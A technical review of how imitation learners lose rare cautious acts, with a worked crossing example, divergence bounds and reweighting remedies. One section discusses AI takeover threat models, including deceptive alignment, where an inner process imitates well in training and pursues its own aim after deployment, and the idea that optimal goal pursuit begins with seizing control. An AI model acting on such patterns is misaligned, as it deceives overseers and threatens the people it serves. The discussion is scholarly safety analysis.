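# Reweighting and constraining imitation learners to preserve protective behaviours

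## What imitation promises for safety, and how rare cautious acts get lost

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of a demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), a person or system that already does the task well. The imitator learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The aim is for the imitator's policy, $\pi_i$, to come close to the demonstrator's, $\pi_d$. How close it must come depends on the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that some tasks require a faithful copy of the demonstrator's path, while others require only a similar end result.

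The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that somebody has to write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that outcomes can be very bad even if the reward only rarely departs from its designers' real aims. An imitator needs good examples instead of a reward written by a designer.

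### Two ways to train an imitator

Behaviour cloning is imitation by supervised learning on recorded situation-action pairs. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took. Each record holds only the action she chose, not the probability with which she chose it, so the imitator has to estimate these probabilities from how often actions appear in the records. The method is simple and needs no contact with the environment during training. A well-known weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations that the demonstrator's own actions led to.

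Adversarial imitation adds a second model, the discriminator, which is a classifier trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard form, known as GAIL. The imitator acts in the environment or a simulation of it. The discriminator learns to classify situation-action pairs by source, and the imitator receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two models until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Because the imitator trains in situations that its own actions bring about, it tends to be more robust than a cloned policy when demonstrations are few.

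### The promise

Imitation is attractive for safety because an imitator should almost never cause what its demonstrator almost never causes. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this to the risk of an AI gaining total control over humanity. They observe that no human has ever gained such control, so an imitator of humans that did would be a very poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a human. Other theorists have argued that some goal-directed process inside a very capable imitator could take over its behaviour. Cohen and Hutter answer six such arguments, but their case assumes that the imitation is good.

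A fidelity guarantee is a provable bound on how far events under the imitator can differ from events under the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove one for an imitator that keeps learning while it acts and hands a decision back to the demonstrator when its leading models of her disagree. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, their theorem bounds its probability under the imitator. This bound falls slowly as the event's probability under the demonstrator falls, roughly as a power of that probability's logarithm. Their proof also requires the imitator's set of candidate models to include the true demonstrator, a condition they concede is often infeasible.

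They note that the result is asymmetric, in that some events may occur only under the demonstrator, but none should occur only under the imitator. For most purposes this is desirable, because an imitator should not introduce new bad behaviours. But the missing events may include protective behaviours, which are acts that lower the chance of serious harm, such as stopping to check or asking before going on. These acts are often rare in the data.

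### A driver at 1,000 crossings

Suppose a car records a careful driver at 1,000 road crossings. A hedge or a parked van blocks her view of the other road at 20 of them, and she stops at 18 of those. The view is clear at the other 980, and she stops at 5. An imitator trained on her record never stops.

| View | Crossings | Driver stops | Driver drives through | Imitator stops | Imitator drives through |
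|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Clear | 980 | 5 | 975 | 0 | 980 |

By most everyday measures this is an excellent imitation. It agrees with the record at 977 crossings out of 1,000. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, expresses the same thing:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

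The driver and the imitator differ most on the event "the car stops". The driver stops with probability 0.023 and the imitator with probability 0, so the distance between them is 0.023.

The imitator looks less safe when measured by the probability ratio, which is its probability of an action, or of a whole history of actions, divided by the demonstrator's. For driving through with a clear view the ratio is 980/975, or about 1.005. For driving through with a blocked view it is 20/2, or 10. If we assume that one blind drive-through in a hundred ends in a collision and that nothing else does, the driver collides about once in 50,000 crossings and the imitator about once in 5,000. The ratios multiply over a history, so the imitator is 100 times as likely as the driver to drive blind through two blocked crossings in a row.

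Total variation does not show this because it measures absolute rather than proportional differences in probability. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from one in a billion to 1% are both differences of about 0.01. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second rise should worry us far more, because people keep devastating events at very low probabilities, and there may be an arbitrarily good reason why a demonstrator never lets a particular thing happen.

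KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measure is not symmetric, because the average runs over whichever distribution comes first. With the imitator first, only the two things it ever does enter the sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator},\text{demonstrator})=0.020\ln\frac{0.020}{0.002}+0.980\ln\frac{0.980}{0.975}\approx 0.046+0.005=0.051 \text{ nats}.$$

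KL(demonstrator, imitator), which papers on imitation usually call the forward divergence, is infinite here because it includes the term $0.018\ln(0.018/0)$ for stopping at a blocked crossing. KL(imitator, demonstrator), usually called the reverse divergence, is 0.051 nats for the same imitator and driver.

The infinite divergence is a limited safeguard because it rules out little besides a probability of exactly zero. An imitator that stops at random at one crossing in a thousand, whatever the view, has a forward divergence of only about 0.12 nats, though it is hardly more careful than one that never stops.

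### How errors build up

Small differences accumulate because a policy acts many times. If crossings are independent, the total variation distance between the driver's histories and the imitator's is about 0.21 over 10 crossings and 0.90 over 100. After 100 crossings, an observer can nearly always tell which of them was driving just by checking whether the car has ever stopped.

In many tasks the steps do affect one another, and this is where behaviour cloning gets its bad name. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its guaranteed performance can worsen with the square of the length of the task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance per step that the imitator errs in situations the demonstrator would meet, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

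$$J(\pi_i)\le J(\pi_d)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Over $T$ steps, the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's behaviour at least once is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a departure, nothing is known about where it will end up, so the bound has to allow for the worst case, an extra cost of up to $T$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$, which is why the bound grows with the square of $T$. With $\varepsilon=0.023$, the bound allows 2.3 units of extra cost over 10 crossings. By 44 crossings it exceeds 44 units, the most any policy could incur, so it is no longer informative.

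Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that one mistake can lead the imitator to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. For example, a car that has rolled blind into a junction faces a scene that barely appears in the driver's record. They also confirm that the bound is tight, since on some tasks the extra cost does grow with $T^2$. Their remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the demonstrator what she would have done in the situations it reached, and add her answers to the training data. This training aims to lower a different error rate, $\varepsilon'$, the chance per step that the imitator errs in the situations it reaches itself. If one wrong action costs at most $u$ over the rest of the task when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the extra cost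 is at most $uT\varepsilon'$.

That is a large improvement when mistakes are recoverable. When they are not, as with a collision, $u$ can grow with $T$ and the improvement vanishes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case even algorithms that can query the demonstrator do no better than behaviour cloning.

The choice of divergence affects these bounds too. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a bound on the loss for tasks without a fixed end that grows with the square of the effective task length and the square root of the forward divergence. For the imitator that never stops, the forward divergence is infinite, so the theorem gives no bound.

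### Why rare behaviours drop out

Distinct behaviours appear in the data as modes, which are separate concentrations of probability. At a blocked crossing, the driver has two modes, stopping and driving through. Mode dropping occurs when an imitator fails to reproduce some of the demonstrator's modes, usually the rare ones.

The reverse divergence penalises this failure only lightly. It averages over the imitator's own actions, so an act that the imitator never performs contributes nothing to the sum. As *f-GAIL* (2020) explains, the forward divergence weights each discrepancy by the demonstrator's probability and the reverse divergence by the learner's. The reverse divergence therefore penalises the imitator heavily for doing what the demonstrator would not do. It penalises an omission only indirectly, because the more often the demonstrator performs the omitted act, the less probability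 remains for the others. At a blocked crossing the penalty is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats, which is not small, but blocked crossings are only 2% of the total, so the average over all crossings is 0.046 nats. Had the driver stopped at only 2 of the 20 blocked crossings, the penalty would have been 0.105 nats per blocked crossing and 0.002 overall. A protective act can thus be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare, or because the demonstrator seldom performs it even in that situation, and the penalty for losing it is much smaller in the second case.

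Researchers have good reasons for choosing an objective with this property. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe demonstrators who avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. If the imitator's policy is too simple to represent both choices, such as a single bell curve over steering angles, the forward divergence pushes it to cover both, and its most likely action is then to steer at the tree. The reverse divergence makes it settle on one side. In their experiments, the reverse divergence did produce policies that settled on one choice, while the forward divergence and GAIL's objective produced unsafe mixtures. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also treats averaging between modes as potentially dangerous. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024)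 adds that the reverse divergence compares the imitator's policy with the demonstrator's in the states the imitator reaches, which helps against the build-up of errors. It also lists several widely used adversarial methods that minimise the reverse divergence in practice.

This all holds for the tree, where left and right are equally safe and the imitator needs only one of them. At the blocked crossing, the modes are not interchangeable. An imitator that learns only to drive through has lost the cautious mode, which is the one that mattered. An imitator that averages the two modes crosses at half speed without looking, which may be no better.

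GAIL's objective lies between the two directions. With an ideal discriminator it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and adds up the results. Ke and colleagues class it as mode-covering, whereas Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, call GAIL "inherently mode-seeking" and report that on its own it failed to capture the full range of walking styles in their demonstrations. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Ke and colleagues reason about policies too simple to hold both modes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, and in the form Ho and Ermon use, it cannot exceed $2\ln 2$, about 1.39 nats. The imitator that never stops scores about 0.024 nats, less than 2% of that maximum.

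Even that small penalty depends on the discriminator being able to detect the difference. An adversarial method estimates a divergence by searching over the functions its discriminator can represent, and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains that this search yields only a lower bound. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that the adversarial objective matches Jensen–Shannon divergence when the discriminator has infinite capacity. Real discriminators have limited capacity, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) includes such limits in its statement of GAIL, restricting both the policies and the cost functions used to evaluate them to those the models can express.

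A discriminator that registers the car's speed but cannot represent whether a hedge blocks the view would find no difference between the driver and an imitator that stops at 23 crossings in 1,000, chosen at random. On average, fewer than one of those 23 stops would be at a blocked crossing. The estimated divergence would be zero, while the true total variation distance would be about 0.035, larger than for the imitator that never stops. Small training batches cause a similar problem for a discriminator that can represent the hedge, because about one in six random batches of 100 crossings contains no stop at a blocked crossing.

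Behaviour cloning can also lose rare cautious acts, even though its usual training loss corresponds to the forward divergence. A cloned policy that cannot distinguish a blocked view from a clear one learns to stop with 2.3% probability at every crossing. If its operators then have it always take the most probable action, it never stops. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning learns to correct mistakes only if corrections appear frequently in the training data, and a careful demonstrator makes few mistakes to correct.

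### Four remedies, and what they put at risk

Designers can give the rare cautious demonstrations more weight in training, so that 18 stops count for more than 18 records in 1,000. They can add a reward for stopping, or a penalty for driving on without a clear view, to the imitation objective. They can constrain the policy, for example by requiring it to stop at a minimum share of blocked crossings and otherwise imitate as closely as possible. Or they can let the imitator abstain by stopping or handing the decision to someone else.

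Imitation's promise of safety depends on the imitator resembling the demonstrator. Rewards, constraints and abstention all change the distribution the imitator reproduces, as does reweighting that depends on the action taken as well as the situation. An imitator that stops at all 20 blocked crossings may well be safer than the driver, but a proof that it behaves as she does no longer applies, and its safety depends partly on the designer's judgement about when stopping helps. Methods that mix imitation with other objectives are already widely used. Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners held near a purely predictive base policy by a KL penalty, and argue that this closeness can fail to keep behaviour within bounds. Designers can instead keep $\pi_d$ as the target and look for training methods that drop fewer of its modes, but an imitator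 that matched it perfectly would still drive blind through two of the 20 blocked crossings, as the driver did.

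## The case for leaving the demonstrator's distribution unchanged

If an imitator has lost its demonstrator's caution, the most direct remedy is to make it imitate her more accurately. Keeping her distribution $\pi_d$ as the target means that nobody has to decide which of her acts are protective. Some of her habits may keep her safe without her knowing it, and an accurate imitator learns those too. Designers also avoid relying on the KL penalties that Cohen and colleagues criticise.

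### What no human has done

Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die would therefore be unlike a human in both respects. They also argue that training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, which would be safe, so anyone who predicts that this ends in catastrophe has to justify every step of their argument.

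Cohen and Hutter consider an argument, which they trace to David Krueger, that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore settle on the first, and the best possible way to achieve most things may begin with seizing control. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense, so the data contradict the simpler explanation. A model that imitates people in most contexts and optimises in a few would also be more complex than one that imitates people throughout.

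Cohen and Hutter are more tentative in their reply to the deceptive alignment argument, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues whose examples concern reinforcement learning. In this argument, a goal-directed process inside the network imitates well during training so that training leaves it intact, then pursues its own aim after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must still contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the scheming part does nothing useful except approve that answer, so training should gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use. They concede that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

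The first premise of the main argument has an obvious weakness. No human has taken control of humanity, but no human has been able to. The historical record is evidence about ability, and it contains no data on what people would do with powers that nobody has had. Similarly, 1,000 crossings in an ordinary car are little evidence of how the driver would behave in a tank. Some people would surely use such powers to rule over the rest.

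The available reply extrapolates from people with ordinary amounts of power. Most of them value extra wealth less as they get richer, and take fewer risks to get it. They usually gain power gradually, and hardly any would want an extinction that killed their own families. A good imitator would share these dispositions. The reply seems fair about extinction but weaker about domination, since plenty of people do seek power and nobody knows how many would stop if they could take all of it. Those who press the objection can still agree that imitators of roughly human ability are safe because they are too weak to take over. But this safety comes from limited ability rather than from the imitator's dispositions, so it lasts only as long as developers maintain that limit.

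Some supporters of imitation want systems that work much faster than humans. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology advances, which would yield an alignment researcher that is effectively superhuman and still trustworthy. The post acknowledges that how to let such a simulation improve itself safely is still unsolved. Any system working on a long project also has to keep learning, and its update rule may not keep it human-like.

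### Average and event-level fidelity

All of this assumes that the imitator imitates well. One sense of imitating well is high average fidelity, which means that the imitator's behaviour differs little from the demonstrator's over a typical stretch of activity. The car that never stops imitates well in this sense.

Event-level fidelity is the stricter requirement that no event, however rare, becomes much more likely when the imitator is in charge. If $P_i(E)$ and $P_d(E)$ are the probabilities of an event $E$ under the imitator and the demonstrator, it requires

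$$P_i(E)\le c\,P_d(E)\quad\text{for every event }E,$$

where $c$ is a modest constant such as 2. The car that never stops fails this test for any $c$ below 10, because it collides ten times as often as the driver.

With $c=2$, the requirement restores most of the caution. The driver goes blind through 2 blocked crossings in 20, so the imitator may do so at no more than 4 in 20 and has to stop at the other 16. Limiting the rate of a harmful event thus sets a minimum rate for the protective act, and the designers never had to identify stopping as protective. The imitator may still drop some of the demonstrator's acts, but only if accidents remain nearly as rare as before.

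The strongest argument for pure fidelity is that lost caution gives designers a reason to demand closer imitation. Lost caution counts against imitation only if they settle for fidelity on average. Fidelity on individual events is harder to obtain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a theorem that covers individual events for an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but its bound shrinks slowly and is too loose to rule out a tenfold rise in ordinary collisions.

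### Hidden codes in adversarial imitation

Adversarial methods tend to drop modes, and in 2017 two groups tried to prevent this by giving the policy an extra input, a latent code, that selects which behaviour to produce. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw a code $c$ at random at the start of each run and keep it fixed until the end. Left to itself, the policy could ignore the code. They therefore train another network, $Q$, to guess the code from the imitator's behaviour, and they reward the policy when the guess is easy. Formally, they add to GAIL's objective a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the history $\tau$, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

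$$L_I=\mathbb{E}[\ln Q(c\mid\tau)]+H(c),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

Their first test was a point moving at constant speed on a plane. The demonstrations contained three kinds of roughly circular path, without labels. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the paths, and GAIL drew circles but learned an average of the three kinds. InfoGAIL recovered all three and assigned each its own code. (For their driving experiments Li and colleagues also penalised collisions and leaving the road, which goes beyond imitation.)

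Wang and colleagues derive the code from the demonstrations. An encoder network compresses each demonstration into a list of numbers, which is given to both the policy and the discriminator, so the discriminator compares the imitator with one demonstration instead of the whole collection. A single demonstration usually contains one style of movement, so the imitator has few modes to drop. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker with 1,200 demonstrations from 60 separately trained policies, many of which had odd gaits. Plain GAIL with the same architecture blended the gaits and produced far less variety. The new method followed individual demonstrations, and it matched their speeds more closely with the adversarial stage than with the encoder and a cloned policy alone.

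These are early results, and neither experiment tested a rare protective act. The three circles were separate styles, and InfoGAIL's code was equally likely to select any of them. Designers using the method must decide in advance how common each code should be, and they may not know this for a behaviour that makes up 2% of the data. A code that stays fixed for a whole run is also better suited to a difference between drivers, such as bold and cautious, than to a single stop in the middle of a journey. Wang and colleagues avoid having to set the frequencies in advance, because they draw their codes from the demonstrations, which preserves the demonstrated frequencies. However, their evidence on variety comes from videos, and they note that adversarial training offers no easy way to measure the quality of what a model has learned.

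### Likelihood training and rare acts

Behaviour cloning usually works by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the log loss, the sum of $\ln(1/\pi_i(a\mid s))$ over every recorded action $a$ and situation $s$. If the imitator gives a recorded action a very low probability, each occurrence of that action adds a large term to the loss.

The car that stops at random at one crossing in a thousand has a forward divergence from the driver of only about 0.12 nats per crossing, but this adds up to 122 nats over the whole record. The record is therefore about $10^{53}$ times less probable under this policy than under one that stops as often as the driver did at each kind of crossing, so maximum likelihood will not choose the random policy if both are available.

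Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this advantage into a guarantee. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the designers choose among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and have $n$ recorded histories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

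$$D_H^2(P_i,P_d)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task, $T$, does not appear in Foster and colleagues' bound, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound, which started from errors at single steps, grew with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues treat a whole history as one observation. They show that the chance of the two policies disagreeing somewhere along a history is the same whichever one is acting, so errors on the imitator's path can be measured using the demonstrator's path, where the data are. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

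However, if a policy has separate parameters for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$, so the bound depends on the length again. A demonstrator who varies her behaviour, as the driver does, is also harder to match than one who always does the same thing in the same situation. Her imitator's shortfall in total reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general.

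The guarantee also covers individual events. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, observe that for any score between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. If the score is 0 when a collision happens and 1 otherwise, the probability of a collision can rise by at most $D_H$. For rare events, the definition of the distance gives a tighter limit:

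$$\sqrt{P_i(E)}\le\sqrt{P_d(E)}+D_H.$$

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, the bound has a 1% chance of failing, each crossing counts as one history, and the driver collides once in 50,000 crossings. With 1,000 recorded crossings, the bound allows the imitator to collide as often as once in 26 crossings. With a million, the limit is about one in 9,000, which rules out the car that never stops, because it collides once in 5,000. To guarantee that the imitator collides at most twice as often as the driver, the designers would need nearly 11 million recorded crossings. A real system might well learn to stop from far fewer, but the proof has to hold for any set of a million candidates, including sets whose policies differ only in acts too rare to show up in a small record.

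Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study omissions directly, in the setting of language models. Their coverage profile is the share of the demonstrator's behaviour that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P_d\!\left[\frac{\pi_d(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}\ge N\right].$$

A low value is good. For the car that never stops, the value is 0.023 at every $N$ because the driver stopped at that share of crossings. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even when the forward divergence is enormous. Each recorded act that is $N$ times less probable under a model than under the demonstrator's policy lowers the model's log-likelihood by $\ln N$ relative to that policy's. If this happens for many acts, the whole record is much less probable under the model than under the demonstrator's policy, so the model cannot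 be the maximum-likelihood choice if that policy is a candidate.

A model with good coverage can still leave out a very rare act. In the simplest example, an act has probability $p^*$ and the record has fewer than about $1/p^*$ entries. There is a fair chance that the act never appears, in which case the model gives it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, but the coverage failure is only $p^*$, which is negligible in the theory. Neglecting it is reasonable for a model that answers questions. But if the missing act is braking for a child who runs into the road, a coverage failure of the same size is a serious loss.

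A falling training loss also does not guarantee that coverage improves. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the divergence kept falling. They propose choosing among saved versions of a model by a tournament designed to find the one with the best coverage, instead of taking the one with the lowest loss. They also show that, for a simplified class of language models, rescaling each training update improves coverage on long sequences. Both changes leave the target distribution unchanged.

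### What closer imitation cannot fix

These guarantees mostly assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, and often it will not be. The driver may slow down because she hears a lorry, and no policy that works from camera images alone can copy that. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if some candidate lies within a small squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, likelihood training can select one whose squared distance is of the order of $T\varepsilon^2$, so the dependence on length returns. They prove that another estimator avoids this growth, but it is impractical to compute. Any method that adds up a loss over single steps, as behaviour cloning does, can suffer this growth in the worst case. If a standard assumption from cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can remove it entirely for the simplified language models they study.

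Even a perfect copy has the demonstrator's accident rate. The driver collides once in 50,000 crossings, or about once in 14 years at ten crossings a day. A fleet of exact copies making a million crossings a day would have 20 collisions a day. Closer imitation could not reduce that number, because the collisions are part of the distribution being copied.

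## The case for giving rare cautious demonstrations more weight

If the designers counted each of the driver's recorded stops ten times in training, an ideal learner would have about two collisions per million crossings, compared with her 20. They would need only a weight $w(s,a)$ that sets how much each record counts, without a reward or new recordings.

### What a weight does to the policy

Weighted behaviour cloning minimises the log loss with each record multiplied by its weight:

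$$L_w(\pi)=\sum_{(s,a)}w(s,a)\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Drawing a record from the data $w$ times as often has the same effect on average. With ample data, the records from a situation $s$ contain each action in proportion to $\pi_d(a\mid s)$, so that situation's part of the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_d(a\mid s)\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Let $Z(s)=\sum_b w(s,b)\,\pi_d(b\mid s)$, which does not depend on the policy being trained. Dividing by $Z(s)$ makes the factors in front of the logarithms sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution $q$. The sum is then the entropy of $q$ plus KL($q$, $\pi$), which is smallest when $\pi=q$. If the model is flexible enough to fit each situation separately, the best policy is therefore

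$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{w(s,a)\,\pi_d(a\mid s)}{\sum_b w(s,b)\,\pi_d(b\mid s)}.$$

A state weight is the same for every action in a situation, so it cancels from this fraction and leaves $\pi_d$ as the target. Suppose the designers give weight 10 to every record from a blocked crossing, whether the driver stopped or not. Blocked crossings then make up 17% of the training weight instead of 2%, but the best policy still stops at 90% of them. The weight only increases the penalty for mistakes at these crossings, which focuses training on them.

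The cancellation is exact only for the ideal learner. If a model cannot tell a blocked view from a clear one, the state weight raises its stopping rate at every crossing from 2.3% to 15.7%. The driver does not stop at that rate at either kind of crossing.

An action weight depends on the action as well, and it changes the target even for an ideal learner. Weight 10 on every stop multiplies the odds of stopping by ten in every situation. At clear crossings, the driver's 5 stops count as 50 against her 975 drive-throughs, so the imitator stops 50 times in 1,025, or 4.9% of the time. The table gives the probability of stopping under each weight:

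| View | Driver stops | Imitator stops, weight 10 on blocked crossings | Imitator stops, weight 10 on stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| Clear | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.049 |

Over 1,000 crossings, the imitator with the action weight drives blind about 0.2 times, compared with twice for the driver. It also stops at about 48 of the 980 clear crossings, while she stops at 5. That is 24 extra stops for each blind drive-through avoided. Designers could avoid the extra stops by weighting only the stops at blocked crossings, but they would have to know which stops those were.

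Because weights multiply, they work best on acts that the demonstrator already performs reliably. If the driver had stopped at only 2 of the 20 blocked crossings, a weight of 10 would raise her imitator's stopping rate there from 10% to 53%, and reaching 99% would take a weight of 891. If she had never stopped, no weight would help, because an action that the demonstrator never takes in a situation keeps probability zero whatever its weight. This is also one of the main attractions of weighting, since it means an ideal weighted imitator can only change how often it does the things she does.

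### Weights in adversarial imitation

Behaviour cloning learns the demonstrator's action probabilities separately for each situation, which is why a state weight can cancel. GAIL compares how often situation-action pairs occur, and this depends on where the imitator goes as well as on what it does there. Let $d_d(s)$ be the share of the demonstrator's time spent in situation $s$. If the designers weight the demonstrations by $w(s)$ and leave the imitator's experience unweighted, the imitator has to match

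$$\frac{w(s)\,d_d(s)\,\pi_d(a\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}w(s')\,d_d(s')}.$$

Weighting leaves the driver's action probabilities in each situation unchanged, but it makes the weighted situations more common than they were for her. With a weight of 10 on blocked crossings, about one in six crossings in the imitator's target distribution is blocked.

A car with a fixed route cannot do this. Even if it drives as the driver does at each crossing, an ideal discriminator can still tell its crossings from the weighted data. A car that chooses its own route can earn more reward by seeking out hedges. If it matched the weighted data perfectly, it would be exactly as careful as the driver at any given crossing, but it would collide about once in 5,900 crossings, hardly better than the car that never stops, which collides once in 5,000.

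Designers can avoid this by applying the same state weight to the imitator's experience. The two weighted distributions then match only if the original ones do, and the discriminator's training batches contain more blocked crossings and are less likely to lack cautious stops. An action weight applied to both sides would also cancel, so designers who want more stopping have to weight only the demonstrations. They can keep the frequency of situations unchanged by dividing each action weight by $Z(s)$, but they first have to estimate how often the driver stops in each situation.

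### Keyframe weighting

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of weighting in simulated driving, using imitators that see several recent camera frames instead of one. Researchers had reported for more than 15 years that the extra frames sometimes made cloned policies worse, even though they show how fast things are moving and a single image does not.

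Wen and colleagues attribute this to copying. A demonstrator's action is usually the same as her previous one, so a policy can predict most of the record by working out her last action from the frames and repeating it. In a recording of her waiting at a red light, such a policy makes only one wrong prediction, when the light turns green and she sets off. On the road, it repeats its own last action instead of hers, so it never sets off. Copying can also remove caution, as when a demonstrator brakes as soon as a pedestrian comes into view but the copying policy brakes late or not at all, an example given by Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*.

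To explain why training favours copying, Wen and colleagues compare the errors of two policies. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the frames show a change of action that the demonstrator's earlier actions do not predict, and the copying policy makes one unit of error at each, so its average error is $\epsilon$. A policy that drives well also has some error, because the recordings are noisy and the model is imperfect. If that error exceeds $\epsilon$, training selects the copying policy. Giving the changes extra weight increases the copying policy's weighted error. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not fully rigorous.

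To find the changes, they train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions, without images. The keyframes are the frames where this network makes large errors. In the driving experiments, the 10% of frames with the largest errors received weight 5, which gave them 36% of the total training weight. The whole preparation took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset.

This is an action weight, because the error depends on what the demonstrator did. If she has been driving steadily, the method gives a high weight to a frame where she brakes but not to one where she carries on. But it can give just as much weight to setting off as to braking, so it does not favour caution as such.

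They tested it on the hardest standard benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, the one with the most pedestrians and traffic. The demonstrator was a program with access to the simulator's internal state. They trained three policies with each method and ran each policy three times on 100 test drives. In one version the policy received the car's speed, and in the other it had to infer the speed from the images. The table gives average success rates and the number of collisions per 100 drives. The last row shows results for the method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in which the demonstrator provides the action to take in situations the imitator has reached.

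| Training method | Success, speed given | Collisions, speed given | Success, speed withheld | Collisions, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 48.4 | 9.2% | 84.7 |
| Several frames | 33.0% | 52.1 | 25.7% | 60.9 |
| Several frames, keyframe weights | 43.4% | 42.6 | 36.8% | 45.3 |
| Several frames, 120,000 queries to the demonstrator | 35.2% | 60.0 | 28.3% | 62.7 |

When the speed was withheld, keyframe weights cut collisions by about a quarter and raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. When it was provided, the weighted policy did about as well as the simpler single-frame policy. In three simulated walking and running tasks, a smoother version of the weights raised the average reward from 740 to 951, from 615 to 819, and from 614 to 769.

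Collision counts are an imperfect measure of safety here. One comparison method repeatedly raised the weight of frames that earlier policies got wrong. It had only 19 collisions when given the speed, but its car averaged about 2 km/h and completed 3 drives in 100. Rarity alone was also a poor guide to which frames matter. When Wen and colleagues grouped actions into six clusters and gave more weight to the rarer ones, success fell to 20% with the speed given and 15% without it, worse than with no weights. Even the keyframe policy had more than 40 collisions per 100 drives.

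When given the speed, the weighted policy had 22% lower imitation error on new demonstrations at the keyframes and 27% higher error elsewhere. It drove better even though its average error was 10% higher, so a designer choosing between the two policies by average error would have picked the worse one.

With the speed withheld, the weighted policy had lower error on both kinds of frame. It also had lower unweighted error on the training data, even though the unweighted policy was trained to minimise that error. The weights seem to have helped the learner find a better solution to the original problem, as a state weight can. This may be because the demonstrator was a program. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, that action has probability 1, and even an action weight cannot change that probability. The program's choices could still look random to an imitator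 that saw less than the program did, and the recording procedure deliberately disturbed 10% of the program's actions, so the weights may also have changed the target somewhat.

Copying can also be remedied without weights. Chuang and colleagues divide the network in two. One part sees the past frames and learns to predict only how the action will change, so retaining the previous action helps it little. The other part chooses the action from the current frame and a summary from the first part. The network is still trained to match the demonstrator's own distribution, and they claim better results than keyframe weighting in both the driving simulator and the walking and running tasks.

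### Recent methods for choosing weights

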